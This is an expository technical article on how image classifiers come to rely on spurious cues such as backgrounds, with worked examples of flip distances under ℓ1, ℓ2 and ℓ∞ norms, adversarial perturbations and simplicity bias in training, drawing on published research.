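# How classifiers that rely on spurious cues fail when the cue is removed, rotated or recoloured

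## What a spurious cue is and what counts as a flipped output

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. Most are neural networks. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its labels for example pictures match the ones people gave. With two classes, the network in effect computes one score, f(x), for the picture x, and the sign of that score determines the label, such as "waterbird" above zero and "landbird" below it. With more classes, the network computes a score for each and returns the label with the highest score.

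This procedure does not specify which properties of the picture should drive the score. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most of the butterfly pictures also show flowers, and most of the pictures of the tench, a freshwater fish, show the angler holding it. A network can label many tench pictures correctly by detecting anglers. The angler is a spurious cue, a property that occurs with a class in the training data but does not make anything a member of that class. A core feature, such as the shape of a fish's fins or a bird's bill, belongs to the object that the label names.

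Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines spurious correlations relative to a prior specification of which input features are relevant to solving the task as intended. Any correlation between the label and another feature is then spurious, however strong it is. Some of these correlations exist in the world (waterbirds do spend more time near water), while others come from how people collected the pictures, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. If the task were to name the habitat, water would be the core feature and the bird the spurious cue. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this reversal. Their network named the background correctly for 77.4% of the pictures in its worst group, and for 93.1% once they removed the birds.

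### Waterbirds

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard example, a data set of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new scenes. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, puffins and mallards, are labelled waterbirds, and all other species are labelled landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land.

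Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and 1,057 show waterbirds on water. Only 184 show landbirds on water, and 56 show waterbirds on land. In the test set, which has 5,794 images according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023), each class is half on land and half on water.

Now take a rule that ignores the bird altogether and answers "waterbird" whenever it finds water. It labels 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, which is 95%, and it would do equally well on any fresh set of pictures with the same mix. A real bird detector that gets one bird in twenty wrong would also score 95%. The accuracy figure is the same and the rules have almost nothing in common. The general point is a simple inequality. For any two rules g and h,

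|accuracy(g) − accuracy(h)| ≤ P(g(x) ≠ h(x)),

where P is the share of pictures on which the rules disagree. The water rule and a perfect bird detector disagree on 5% of pictures like those in the training set, so no accuracy measurement on such pictures can put more than five points between them. On the evenly mixed test set they disagree on half. There the water rule drops to 50%, and on the pictures that break the usual pairing it is wrong every time.

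In a smaller demonstration, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*) trained a simple network to separate stars from moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network could solve this task by using shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing it on new pictures with the same layout could not show which rule it had learned. When Geirhos and colleagues broke the link between shape and position, accuracy fell to the level of guessing because the network had learned position.

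A network trained in the ordinary way on Waterbirds ends up between a pure bird rule and a pure background rule. Sagawa and colleagues measured an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The average weights each combination by its share of the skewed training set, so it estimates accuracy on pictures like the training ones. A pure background rule would have scored zero on the worst group, so the network was also using the bird, though not enough. The 60.0% is only a rough guide, because worst-group accuracy varies widely with training settings. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the same kind of network under eight combinations of ordinary settings and got worst-group accuracies from 24.1% to 76.5%, while mean accuracy stayed between 94.4% and 98.1%. Some of the birds are also mislabelled, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation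 via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports separate results on a corrected version of the dataset.

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) still uses a harsher variant, which drops the 240 exceptions from training. Bird and background then predict the training label equally well, so which one the classifier relies on depends only on the biases of the training procedure, such as simplicity bias, the tendency to use the simplest predictive feature and neglect more complex ones. In Kirichenko and colleagues' version of this experiment, worst-group accuracy was 91.9% after training on evenly mixed backgrounds, 73.8% with the usual 5% of exceptions and 38.4% with none.

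### Flips, and three ways to change an input

Group accuracies compare different birds on different backgrounds. A more direct test is to alter a single picture and check whether its label changes. If x′ is the altered picture, the output has flipped when f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs. This counts as a flip regardless of which label was correct, and moving a landbird from a lake to a forest may well flip a wrong answer to a right one. If the score changes a lot without crossing zero, the output has not flipped.

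For Waterbirds there is a fairly good picture of what happens inside. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a trained network on the full pictures, on the birds alone and on the backgrounds alone, and found that the score of a full picture is roughly the sum of the other two:

f(bird on background) ≈ f(bird alone) + f.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mallard contributes +2 to the score, a lake +1.5 and a forest −3. The mallard scores 3.5 on the lake and −1 in the forest. The bird contributes +2 in both cases, which is too little to outweigh the forest.

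A cue edit is a change that a person can describe in a few words and that leaves the object as it was. Examples are swapping the lake for the forest, removing a watermark, recolouring a digit and adding a road to a scene. The person who makes the edit decides in advance which property to test, so a flip can be attributed to that property, provided the edit changed nothing else.

An adversarial perturbation starts from the opposite end. Here a search procedure looks for any change δ that flips the output, subject only to a limit on its size:

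find δ such that sign f(x + δ) ≠ sign f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖δ‖ measures how large the change is, and its limit ε is called the budget. The change often looks like faint noise and need not correspond to anything a person could name. It is specific to the classifier under attack, so Geirhos and colleagues describe such attacks as tests on worst-case data for one particular model. In adversarial training, developers add perturbed pictures to the training data.

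Finally, the setting may change without anyone editing the images. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there. This is the kind of change that matters in practice, but it is the hardest to interpret because a new hospital brings different patients, machines and staff all at once. The fall in accuracy showed that something was wrong, but finding the token required a closer look at the scans.

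Cue edits and adversarial perturbations can both be small, but in different senses. Three norms are commonly used to measure the size of a change. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the values in the picture, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the old picture and the new one, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual size for Waterbirds, has 150,528 values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the sizes of three changes to such a picture: faint noise that moves every value by 8/255, a new background that moves three quarters of the values by 0.3 each, and a white square of 10 by 10 pixels on a black area, which is about the size of a small watermark.

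| Norm | Formula | Faint noise | New background | Small white mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Σ\|δᵢ\| | about 4,700 | about 33,900 | 300 |
| ℓ2 | √(Σδᵢ²) | 12.2 | 100.8 | 17.3 |
| ℓ∞ | max \|δᵢ\| | 0.03 | 0.3 | 1 |

Repainting the background is conceptually simple, but it is seven to ten times as large a change as the noise on every measure, so a search limited to changes the size of the noise could never find it. The white mark is the smallest of the three changes under ℓ1 and the largest under ℓ∞. A claim that a small change flipped a classifier therefore means little without the measure used. Even a classifier that withstands every perturbation within some size limit may still flip when the forest replaces the lake in the background.

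### The missing cue and the misleading cue

A classifier that relies on a cue can miss an object that appears without the cue, or report an object that is not there because the cue is present. As examples, Geirhos and colleagues mention networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach and a network that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) measured both missed objects and false detections in multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. Such a model is in effect a classifier with the labels "yes" and "no" when it is asked whether a picture shows a certain object. Meta's Llama-3.2 recognised a fire hydrant 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. It reported a hydrant in streets without one seven times as often as in unrelated pictures.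 Qwen3.5, the newest of the five models compared, from 2026, followed the same pattern. Averaged over the object classes of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, its recognition rate was 96.9% with the strongest cue present and 86.4% without it. In pictures that lacked the object, its rate of false detections was 0.3% without the cue and 6.8% with it.

These are not strict flips, because Hosseini and colleagues sorted existing photographs by how clearly a cue appeared in them, and a hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller or worse lit than one on a street. For each object, they also picked the cue with the largest effect out of as many as 32 candidates, which raises the averages, although the effects did stand out against a random baseline. The figures do establish that models newer than the networks of 2019 still have the problem. According to the same paper, however, such models no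 longer have difficulty with Waterbirds when they answer without special training.

Placing a mallard in front of a forest, as Waterbirds does, removes the cue for "waterbird" and adds the cue for "landbird", so an experiment that only swaps backgrounds cannot separate the effects of the two changes. A plain grey background only removes the cue. When Kirichenko and colleagues put their birds on grey, a network whose worst-group accuracy had been 73.8% reached 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds on grey. Losing the matching background therefore reduced this network's accuracy very little, and most of its errors came from misleading backgrounds.

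### What "shortcut" means

Researchers often call a spurious cue a shortcut, but they disagree on what makes something one. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three definitions in use. Under the first, a shortcut is anything that gives high accuracy on data like the training data but fails when the data change. Geirhos and colleagues use the word in a similar way, but apply it to the decision rule rather than the cue. Under the second definition, a shortcut is a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal. Under the third, it is any feature that is brittle under adversarial attack.

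The definitions can classify the same cue differently, even in ordinary cases. A forest background does not make a bird a landbird, and relying on it fails when birds appear in unusual places, so it is a shortcut by both the causal test and the test of changed data. But turning a forest into a lake takes a large change in pixels, so the background need not be brittle under attack. If shortcuts are defined by failure on new data, they also can't be identified until someone finds data where the rule fails.

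Li and colleagues propose a definition of a shortcut that compares features in pairs. A core feature takes the same value on two inputs exactly when the inputs have the same label. To test another feature against it, they look at pairs of inputs on which one feature matches and the other differs. Suppose the task is to say whether a coloured digit is below 5, and colour is the suspected shortcut. A classifier that uses only colour will give different labels to a red 3 and a green 3, and the same label to a red 3 and a red 8. Their measure of shortcut bias combines these two kinds of mistake into a number between 0 and 1. This classifier scores 1, while one that always uses the digit scores 0. The measure is useful because it shows how much a classifier relies on a shortcut. But the definition is very broad. Li and colleagues prove that where a core feature exists, any classifier that is sometimes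 right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut relative to it, and a person may not be able to name that shortcut, let alone edit it.

Below, "shortcut" means the same as spurious cue, in the sense given for the angler and the tench. A shortcut is a property of the data, whether or not a given classifier uses it. The term does not imply failure on new data or brittleness under attack. Experiments are needed to determine how far a classifier relies on the cue. An object-based detector is a classifier that hardly relies on such cues. Its output depends on core features, so it stays much the same when the lake behind the mallard becomes a forest.

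## How far an input must move before the output flips

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

The flip distance is the size of the smallest change to an input that flips the classifier's output. It has an exact formula for a linear classifier. Many methods for networks start from that formula, though networks that label photographs are far more complicated than linear classifiers.

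### The score divided by the dual norm

Add a change δ to the input. The score becomes f(x) + w·δ, and the shift w·δ is the same for every x because the weights are fixed. To flip a positive score, the shift must be negative and at least as large as the score. The flip distance therefore depends on how far a change of a given size can move the score. The dual norm ‖w‖∗ measures this. As *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines it, it is the largest shift that any change of size 1 can produce:

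‖w‖∗ = max |w·δ| over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.

A change of size s then moves the score by at most s × ‖w‖∗. A flip needs a shift of |f(x)|, so no change smaller than |f(x)| / ‖w‖∗ can flip the output. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove that some change of exactly this size brings the score to zero, for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms and all those in between. Hence

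flip distance = |f(x)| / ‖w‖∗.

The output changes sign only just beyond zero, so *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) lengthens its changes to the input by 2% to cross the boundary. The paper derives the ℓ2 case from the geometry of a point and a plane.

The dual norm depends on how the size of a change is measured, because that determines which change moves the score most efficiently. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so the most efficient change alters only the value with the largest absolute weight, and the dual norm is that absolute weight. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change, so every value can move by that amount without increasing the norm, and the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the most efficient change is proportional to the weights. With weights of 3 and 4 and a score of 10, the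 flip distance is 10/4 = 2.5 under ℓ1, 10/5 = 2 under ℓ2 and 10/7 ≈ 1.43 under ℓ∞.

A high score does not by itself mean that the input is far from a flip, because doubling all the weights and the constant doubles both the score and the dual norm, leaving the distance unchanged. With more than two labels, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare the predicted label with each rival. They divide the gap between the two scores by the dual norm of the difference between the two sets of weights, then take the smallest result. The nearest rival may not be the label with the second-highest score.

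### One cue and sixteen parts

Suppose a bird classifier receives 17 values. One describes the background, which is the spurious cue, and the other 16 describe parts of the bird, such as its bill and feet. Each value is +1 if it suggests a waterbird and −1 if it suggests a landbird. All 17 values are +1 for a typical waterbird and −1 for a typical landbird.

A cue-only detector uses the cue as its score, while an object-based detector averages the 16 parts. Both give the typical waterbird a score of 1. The cue-only detector's only weight is 1, so its flip distance is 1 under all three norms. The object-based detector's weights are each 1/16 and have an ℓ2 norm of √(16 × (1/16)²) = 1/4, so its ℓ2 flip distance is 4. The smallest change that brings its score to 0 moves every part from +1 to 0, a straight-line distance of √16 = 4.

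Under ℓ∞, the object-based detector loses its advantage because its 16 weights add up to 1, which makes its distance 1, the same as the cue-only detector's. An ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker who can erase one value can erase all of them. Under ℓ1, the object-based detector has a distance of 16, which makes it 16 times as hard to flip as the cue-only detector, compared with four times as hard under ℓ2 and no harder under ℓ∞. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore includes the norm and the size limit in its definition of a robust classifier.

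No other detector could do better under ℓ∞. The all-zeros point is at ℓ∞ distance 1 from both typical birds, and a classifier that tells the birds apart must label that point differently from at least one of them, so at least one bird is within 1 of a flip. The same kind of limit applies to real pictures. Risse and colleagues found two pictures of German traffic signs with different labels whose pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, differ by at most about 0.07. A classifier that labels both correctly must therefore leave at least one within about 0.035 of a flip. For handwritten digits, the closest pair with different labels differs by 0.88.

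Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) point out in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that no single norm is right for every task. They think ℓ∞ probably suits handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. But they prefer ℓ2 for a set of pale sports balls they drew. Any two of these pictures differ by less than 0.11 in every pixel, so an ℓ∞ limit of 0.11 would allow an attacker to turn a basketball into a football.

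The formula allows the input to take values that no real bird has. If each part can only be +1 or −1, flipping the object-based detector's output requires reversing nine parts, an ℓ2 change of 6. Flipping the cue-only detector's output requires reversing the cue, a change of 2. The object-based detector's advantage therefore falls from a factor of four to a factor of three.

A small dual norm also helps only if the score does not shrink with it. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, argue that sparse features, each of which uses few pixels, shrink the dual norms and so limit an attacker. But the cue-only detector is as sparse as possible, and its ℓ2 distance is a quarter of the object-based detector's.

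### Removing the cue and reversing it

An attacker may change all 17 values, whereas a cue edit changes only one. Setting the cue to 0 removes it, and setting it to −1 reverses it. Consider a detector with weight a on the cue and weight 1 − a on the average of the parts. For the typical waterbird,

score with the cue = 1, score after removal = 1 − a, score after reversal = 1 − 2a.

The cue-only detector has a = 1. Removing the cue lowers its score to 0, which leaves it undecided, and reversing the cue lowers the score to −1, which flips the label. With a = 0.7, the score is 0.3 after removal, so the label is still "waterbird", but it is −0.4 after reversal. Every detector with a below 1 keeps its label after removal, and every detector with a above 0.5 flips on reversal. The labels after removal are therefore the same for a = 0.9 and a = 0.1, but the scores differ because removal lowers the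 score by a.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use the same arithmetic for linear classifiers with a two-valued cue. Reversing the cue lowers the correct label's score by twice the cue's contribution. Removing the cue lowers the score by only the contribution itself, so it can flip the output only if the remaining evidence already favoured the wrong label. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' test with bird images, in which a plain grey background did far less harm than a misleading one.

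Some cues have no neutral value. If a photographer's signature appears on all the waterbird pictures and none of the landbird pictures, a classifier can treat its absence as evidence for "landbird". Deleting the signature then reverses the cue instead of just removing it. A grey background is a third value, but it may never have appeared in training, and the network may not treat it as neutral.

An edit smaller than the flip distance cannot flip the output. The detector with a = 0.7 has an ℓ2 flip distance of about 1.42, so removing the cue (a change of size 1) cannot flip its output, but reversing the cue (a change of size 2) does. A change larger than the flip distance may still fail, because its direction also matters. Reversing three parts of the bird is a change of about 3.5, yet it lowers this detector's score only from 1 to 0.89. Random noise is even less efficient. Fawzi and colleagues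 calculated that for a linear classifier of pictures with 2,500 pixels, noise must be at least 15 times as large as the smallest flipping change before one random draw in a hundred flips the output.

### A cue with a wide range, and a cue with a small vote

If the cue is instead +6 or −6 and the parts stay at +1 or −1, the cue-only detector gives the typical waterbird a score of 6, and its flip distance is 6 under every norm. Under ℓ2, the object-based detector's flip distance is only 4, so an attacker with a budget of 5 can flip the object-based detector's output but not the cue-only detector's. Reversing the cue is a change of size 12, far beyond that budget, but it still takes the cue-only detector's score from 6 to −6 without changing the bird.

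A cue at ±6 would not count as a shortcut under one of the definitions Li and colleagues list, the one based on brittleness, at least compared with these parts.

An example from Fawzi and colleagues raises the same difficulty. Their pictures contain either a vertical or a horizontal line, and they brighten every pixel of the vertical pictures by a small amount a and darken every pixel of the horizontal ones by the same amount. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels uses only the brightness, and its ℓ2 flip distance is 0.1. A quadratic classifier that uses the direction of the line in pictures of 2 by 2 pixels has a distance of 1/√2, about 0.71. Both classify every picture correctly. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that, at similar accuracy, a larger flip distance indicates that a classifier has learned a stronger concept. This is reasonable when the difference in brightness is small, but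 the brightness classifier's distance in a picture of this size is 2a, which is larger than the line classifier's once a exceeds about 0.35. By their measure, brightness would then be the stronger concept, even though the brightness classifier still does not use the line.

Choosing the most robust linear classifier does not solve this. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* identifies it as the max-margin classifier, the one whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training input in the chosen norm. If the only training inputs are the typical waterbird and the typical landbird, with the cue at ±6, the best ℓ2 weights are 6 for the cue and 1 for each part. The cue then contributes 36 to the score and the parts contribute 16, for a total of 52. This detector has a flip distance of √52, about 7.2, but reversing the cue changes its score to −20. *Don't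 blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) proves that a preference for large margins can make a linear classifier depend more on a shortcut than on a feature that predicts the label perfectly. Trained networks often rely on the cue as well.

With the cue back at ±1, a detector that averages all 17 values has an ℓ2 flip distance of √17, or about 4.12, which is 3% more than the 4 of the detector that ignores the cue. Reversing the cue alone does not flip the output, because the cue is only one of 17 equally weighted values and reversing it lowers the score only to 15/17. The cue therefore makes the detector slightly harder to attack without controlling its output, and researchers have also looked for this effect in trained networks. The gain lasts only while the cue agrees with the bird. For a waterbird on land, the distance falls to about 3.64, below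 the object-based detector's 4.

| Detector | ℓ1 distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance | Original score | Cue removed | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average of 16 parts | 16 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 cue, 0.3 parts | 1.43 | 1.42 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Average of all 17 | 17 | 4.12 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Cue only, cue at ±6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | −6 |
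| Most robust under ℓ2, cue at ±6 | 8.67 | 7.21 | 2.36 | 52 | 16 | −20 |

### From linear classifiers to networks

A neural network has no single set of weights that applies to every picture. Very close to one picture, however, its score usually behaves almost like that of a linear classifier:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ.

The gradient ∇f(x), which lists how fast the score changes with each input value, takes the place of the weights. We can estimate the flip distance by dividing the score by the dual norm of the gradient.

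DeepFool, a procedure by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies this estimate repeatedly. It computes the gradient, takes the step that would flip a linear classifier, and repeats from the new point until the label changes, usually within three rounds. For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the ℓ2 length of the change averaged 0.19% of the image's own. This is only an upper limit on the flip distance, because the search may miss a smaller change.

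How DeepFool compares with the older fast gradient sign method also depends on the norm. The older method takes one step that changes every input value by the same amount, which is the most efficient step against a linear classifier under ℓ∞ but not under ℓ2. On one network that classifies small colour images, its changes were about five times as large as DeepFool's under ℓ2 and three times as large under ℓ∞.

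It is less settled how far the linear approximation holds. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of possible pictures divides into regions within which the score is exactly linear. According to *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018), the formula is exact if it places the flip nearer than the edge of the picture's region. Otherwise, the distance to that edge is only a lower limit on the distance to the flip. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that pictures and their adversarial versions lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. It concludes that this refutes the linearity explanation of adversarial examples.

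That seems too strong, because crossing into a new region matters little if the gradient hardly changes there, as the same paper acknowledges. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) tested the approximation more directly on networks built to resist attack. After a small adversarial step, the scores stayed close to the linear prediction, though less so for a picture that a standard set of attacks could not flip. The paper conjectures that the network is less linear where adversarial examples are hard to find. If so, the estimate is least reliable for the pictures that seem hardest to flip.

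A distance estimated from the gradient can also be badly wrong. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes defences that make the gradient small at the training pictures but make the score bend sharply close by. The small gradient makes the estimated distance large, although the real flip may be near. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) likewise calls linear approximations "quite unreliable" for networks with complicated boundaries, and searches for points on the boundary instead.

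Changing the norm multiplies all of a single linear classifier's flip distances by the same number, so it doesn't change which inputs are closest to flipping. This doesn't hold for a curved boundary. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) gives a set of points that all lie at ℓ2 distance 1 from a parabola but at various ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances. Which of two networks is more robust can also depend on the budget. Risse and colleagues attacked networks trained on small colour pictures. At an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, a network with adversarial training was wrong on 38% of pictures, and one trained by another robust method was wrong on 43%. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network was wrong on 92% and the other on 73%.

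Most cue edits are too large for a gradient to predict their effect. The gradient at a picture of a mallard on a lake describes only small changes to that picture, not a new background. The rule that reversing a cue changes the score twice as much as removing it also requires the cue and the object to contribute additively to the score. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this was roughly true of their Waterbirds network, but it may not be true of others. If water affects a network's score only when the bird's feet are hidden, removing the water will change some scores a great deal and others not at all.

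## Why training settles on the easiest cue

The detectors in the previous section had hand-picked weights, but a real classifier learns its weights in training, usually by stochastic gradient descent. Each step computes a loss that measures how badly the network labels a small batch of examples, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. When several features predict the label equally well, many sets of weights give a low loss, and the training procedure determines which set the network ends up with.

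Training tends to end at weights that use only the simplest feature, a tendency called simplicity bias. Several earlier papers had treated this bias as a virtue because it could explain why networks large enough to memorise their training data still do well on new data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argued that it also makes networks brittle, and built data sets to measure the bias.

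### Counting linear pieces

Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity by its decision boundary, the border between inputs that get different labels. A feature is simpler if the boundary needs fewer linear pieces to reach the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. They give the example of a classifier that separates white swans from bears. Using colour, it needs only one straight boundary and fails only on polar bears. Using shape, it can also classify polar bears correctly, but it needs a far more complicated boundary.

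In the artificial data, each feature is a single number. A linear feature lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so one threshold separates the classes. In a slab feature, the classes alternate along the feature's range. With three slabs, the negative class occupies a band around zero and the positive class a band on each side, so separating them takes two thresholds. Five slabs take four thresholds and seven take six. The main data set has one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, each of which predicts the label perfectly. A random rotation then mixes the 50 numbers, so no feature corresponds to a single input coordinate.

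Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network used by randomising some of them in the test data. They replaced a feature's value in each example with one drawn at random from the whole data set, so the feature kept its usual distribution but carried no information about the label. They then measured AUC, here the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how well the network's scores rank one class above the other. A perfect ranking gives 1.0, and guessing gives 0.5 when the classes are equally common.

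Randomising the linear feature reduced the AUC to 0.5. Randomising all 49 slab features left it at 1.0, as did randomising 249 slab features in a larger version of the data. The predicted labels did not change, and the distribution of scores was essentially identical before and after, so the slab features had almost no influence on the model's output.

When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy. Whether networks use a feature also depends on how simple the other features are. In a data set with one five-slab feature and many seven-slab features, the networks relied only on the five-slab feature, although they had ignored that kind of feature when a linear one was available.

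Shah and colleagues tried three optimisers, four activation functions, several strengths of regularisation, and starting weights from a tenth to ten times the usual size. None of these changed the result. Starting from a network that already classified by seven-slab features did make some difference. When they continued training this network on data with a linear feature added, it began to use the linear feature but kept some of its reliance on the slabs. A network that started with weights halfway between these trained weights and random ones lost all reliance on the slabs.

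### How the simple feature gets ahead

Shah and colleagues also prove a theorem for a small network and a stripped-down data set. The label y is +1 or −1. The first input equals the label. The second is a three-slab feature reduced to points: it is 0 for negative examples, and +1 or −1 with equal chance for positive ones. The other d − 2 inputs are random noise. The network has one hidden layer of k units,

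f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x),

in which the outer weights vⱼ stay fixed at ±1/√k and training adjusts only the inner weights wⱼ. For large d, after a limited number of steps, the network has, with high probability, a test error close to zero and these inner weights:

linear feature: |w₁ⱼ| ≈ 2/√k, slab feature: |w₂ⱼ| = O(1/(√(dk) log d)).

The weight on the linear feature is larger by a factor of at least about √d, while the weight on the slab feature barely moves from its random starting value.

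The proof shows where the difference comes from. Each example pushes a weight by an amount proportional to the label times the feature's value, provided the hidden unit is active for that example. For the linear feature this product is always 1. All the examples push the same way, and the weight grows by about ηvⱼ/2 at every step, where η is the step size. For the slab feature, half of the positive examples push the weight up and half push it down, and the negative examples do nothing. What remains after the cancellation is

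change in w₂ⱼ ≈ (ηvⱼ/4) · [Φ((w₁ⱼ + w₂ⱼ)/s) − Φ((w₁ⱼ − w₂ⱼ)/s)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the size of the unit's weights on the noise. When w₂ⱼ is close to zero the two terms are nearly equal, so the slab feature can grow only if the unit already responds to one side of it more than the other.

The network also has little time to learn the slab. The theorem uses the hinge loss, under which an example stops contributing to the gradient once its score has the right sign and a size of at least 1. After about 4/η steps, the linear feature alone has brought practically every example close to that point, so little loss is left to correct. The theorem covers training only up to then. Researchers call a related effect gradient starvation. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem usually cited for it proves that a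 stronger feature lowers the network's final response to a weaker one, but does not directly show that the weaker feature's gradients shrink during training.

### A digit above a photograph

Shah and colleagues stacked handwritten digits from the MNIST collection on small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Every picture in one class shows a zero above a car, and every picture in the other shows a one above a truck. After four standard image networks had learned to tell the classes apart, randomising the digits reduced their AUC to between 0.50 and 0.53, while randomising the photographs left it at 1.00. Two other pairings of digits and photographs gave nearly the same figures. Yet the photographs contain plenty of evidence, since GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to classify them without the digits.

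This is weaker evidence of a preference than the slab experiments, because the two halves are not equally predictive. A network that recognizes the digits perfectly gains no accuracy from a feature that is right 95.4% of the time. No one counted the linear pieces that each half requires either, so it is an assumption, though a very reasonable one, that digits are simpler than cars and trucks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) used the same data and reports finding networks that do use the photographs, which ordinary training does not find. It did this by treating the top-ranked components in an analysis of the training dynamics as the most important features.

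Relying on one feature also shortens the ℓ2 flip distance, as it did for the cue-only bird detector. The flip distance of a classifier that averages d one-feature classifiers grows as √d, while the flip distance of a network that uses only the linear feature does not depend on d. If every feature has to move equally far, the averaging classifier's flip distance is about 7 times the network's with 50 features and about 16 times with 250.

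Shah and colleagues tested the argument with universal perturbations, each a single change that flips a network's output for many different inputs when added to them. On the data with one linear and many five-slab features, 99.6% of the perturbation's ℓ2 norm was in the linear feature. For DenseNet121 on the stacked pictures, 99.3% was in the digit. Networks of three different designs led to almost the same perturbation on the artificial data. If networks all settle on the same feature, that would explain why a perturbation computed for one often works against another.

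Adversarial training did not get networks to use the more complex features in an experiment by Shah and colleagues, even though those features would have helped the networks withstand larger changes to the input. The data had ten five-slab features with narrow gaps between the classes and ten seven-slab features with wide ones. The five-slab features alone allow a classifier to withstand ℓ2 changes of up to 0.30, and all twenty together allow 0.62. When training used attacks of up to 0.25, wide networks learned to withstand them by combining several five-slab features. At 0.30 and above, where the networks would have needed the seven-slab features, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%.

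On the stacked pictures, adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 raised accuracy under attack from about zero to between 98% and 99%. Shah and colleagues write that the networks still ignored the photographs, but their table gives accuracies of about 50% under the heading of randomised photographs. A network that ignored the photographs would keep its accuracy when they were randomised. The figures would make sense if the column recorded randomised digits, but as printed they do not support the conclusion, and the slab experiment is better evidence.

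### What makes a cue easy

Counting linear pieces works for slabs, but the pieces needed to recognise a bird's bill or a lake are hard to count. Another approach is to train a network on several cues that each predict the label perfectly, then test which one it follows. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, used small pictures of simple shapes that varied in colour, size, shape and orientation. All four cues always agreed in training but varied independently in testing, so the network's answers showed which cue it followed. With three classes, a network that follows only one cue scores 100% when that cue defines the right answer, and 33.3% when any other cue does.

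Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network on images in which colour, size, shape and orientation all predicted the label. All three relied on colour far more than on any other cue. Two of them did no better than chance when tested on the other cues, while the third, a convolutional network called ResNet20, also used size to some extent, followed by shape and then orientation. When colour no longer predicted the label, the networks relied on size instead. On photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. No single cue dominated there, and the three together did not fully account for the networks' accuracy, which suggests that the networks also used something that nobody had labelled.

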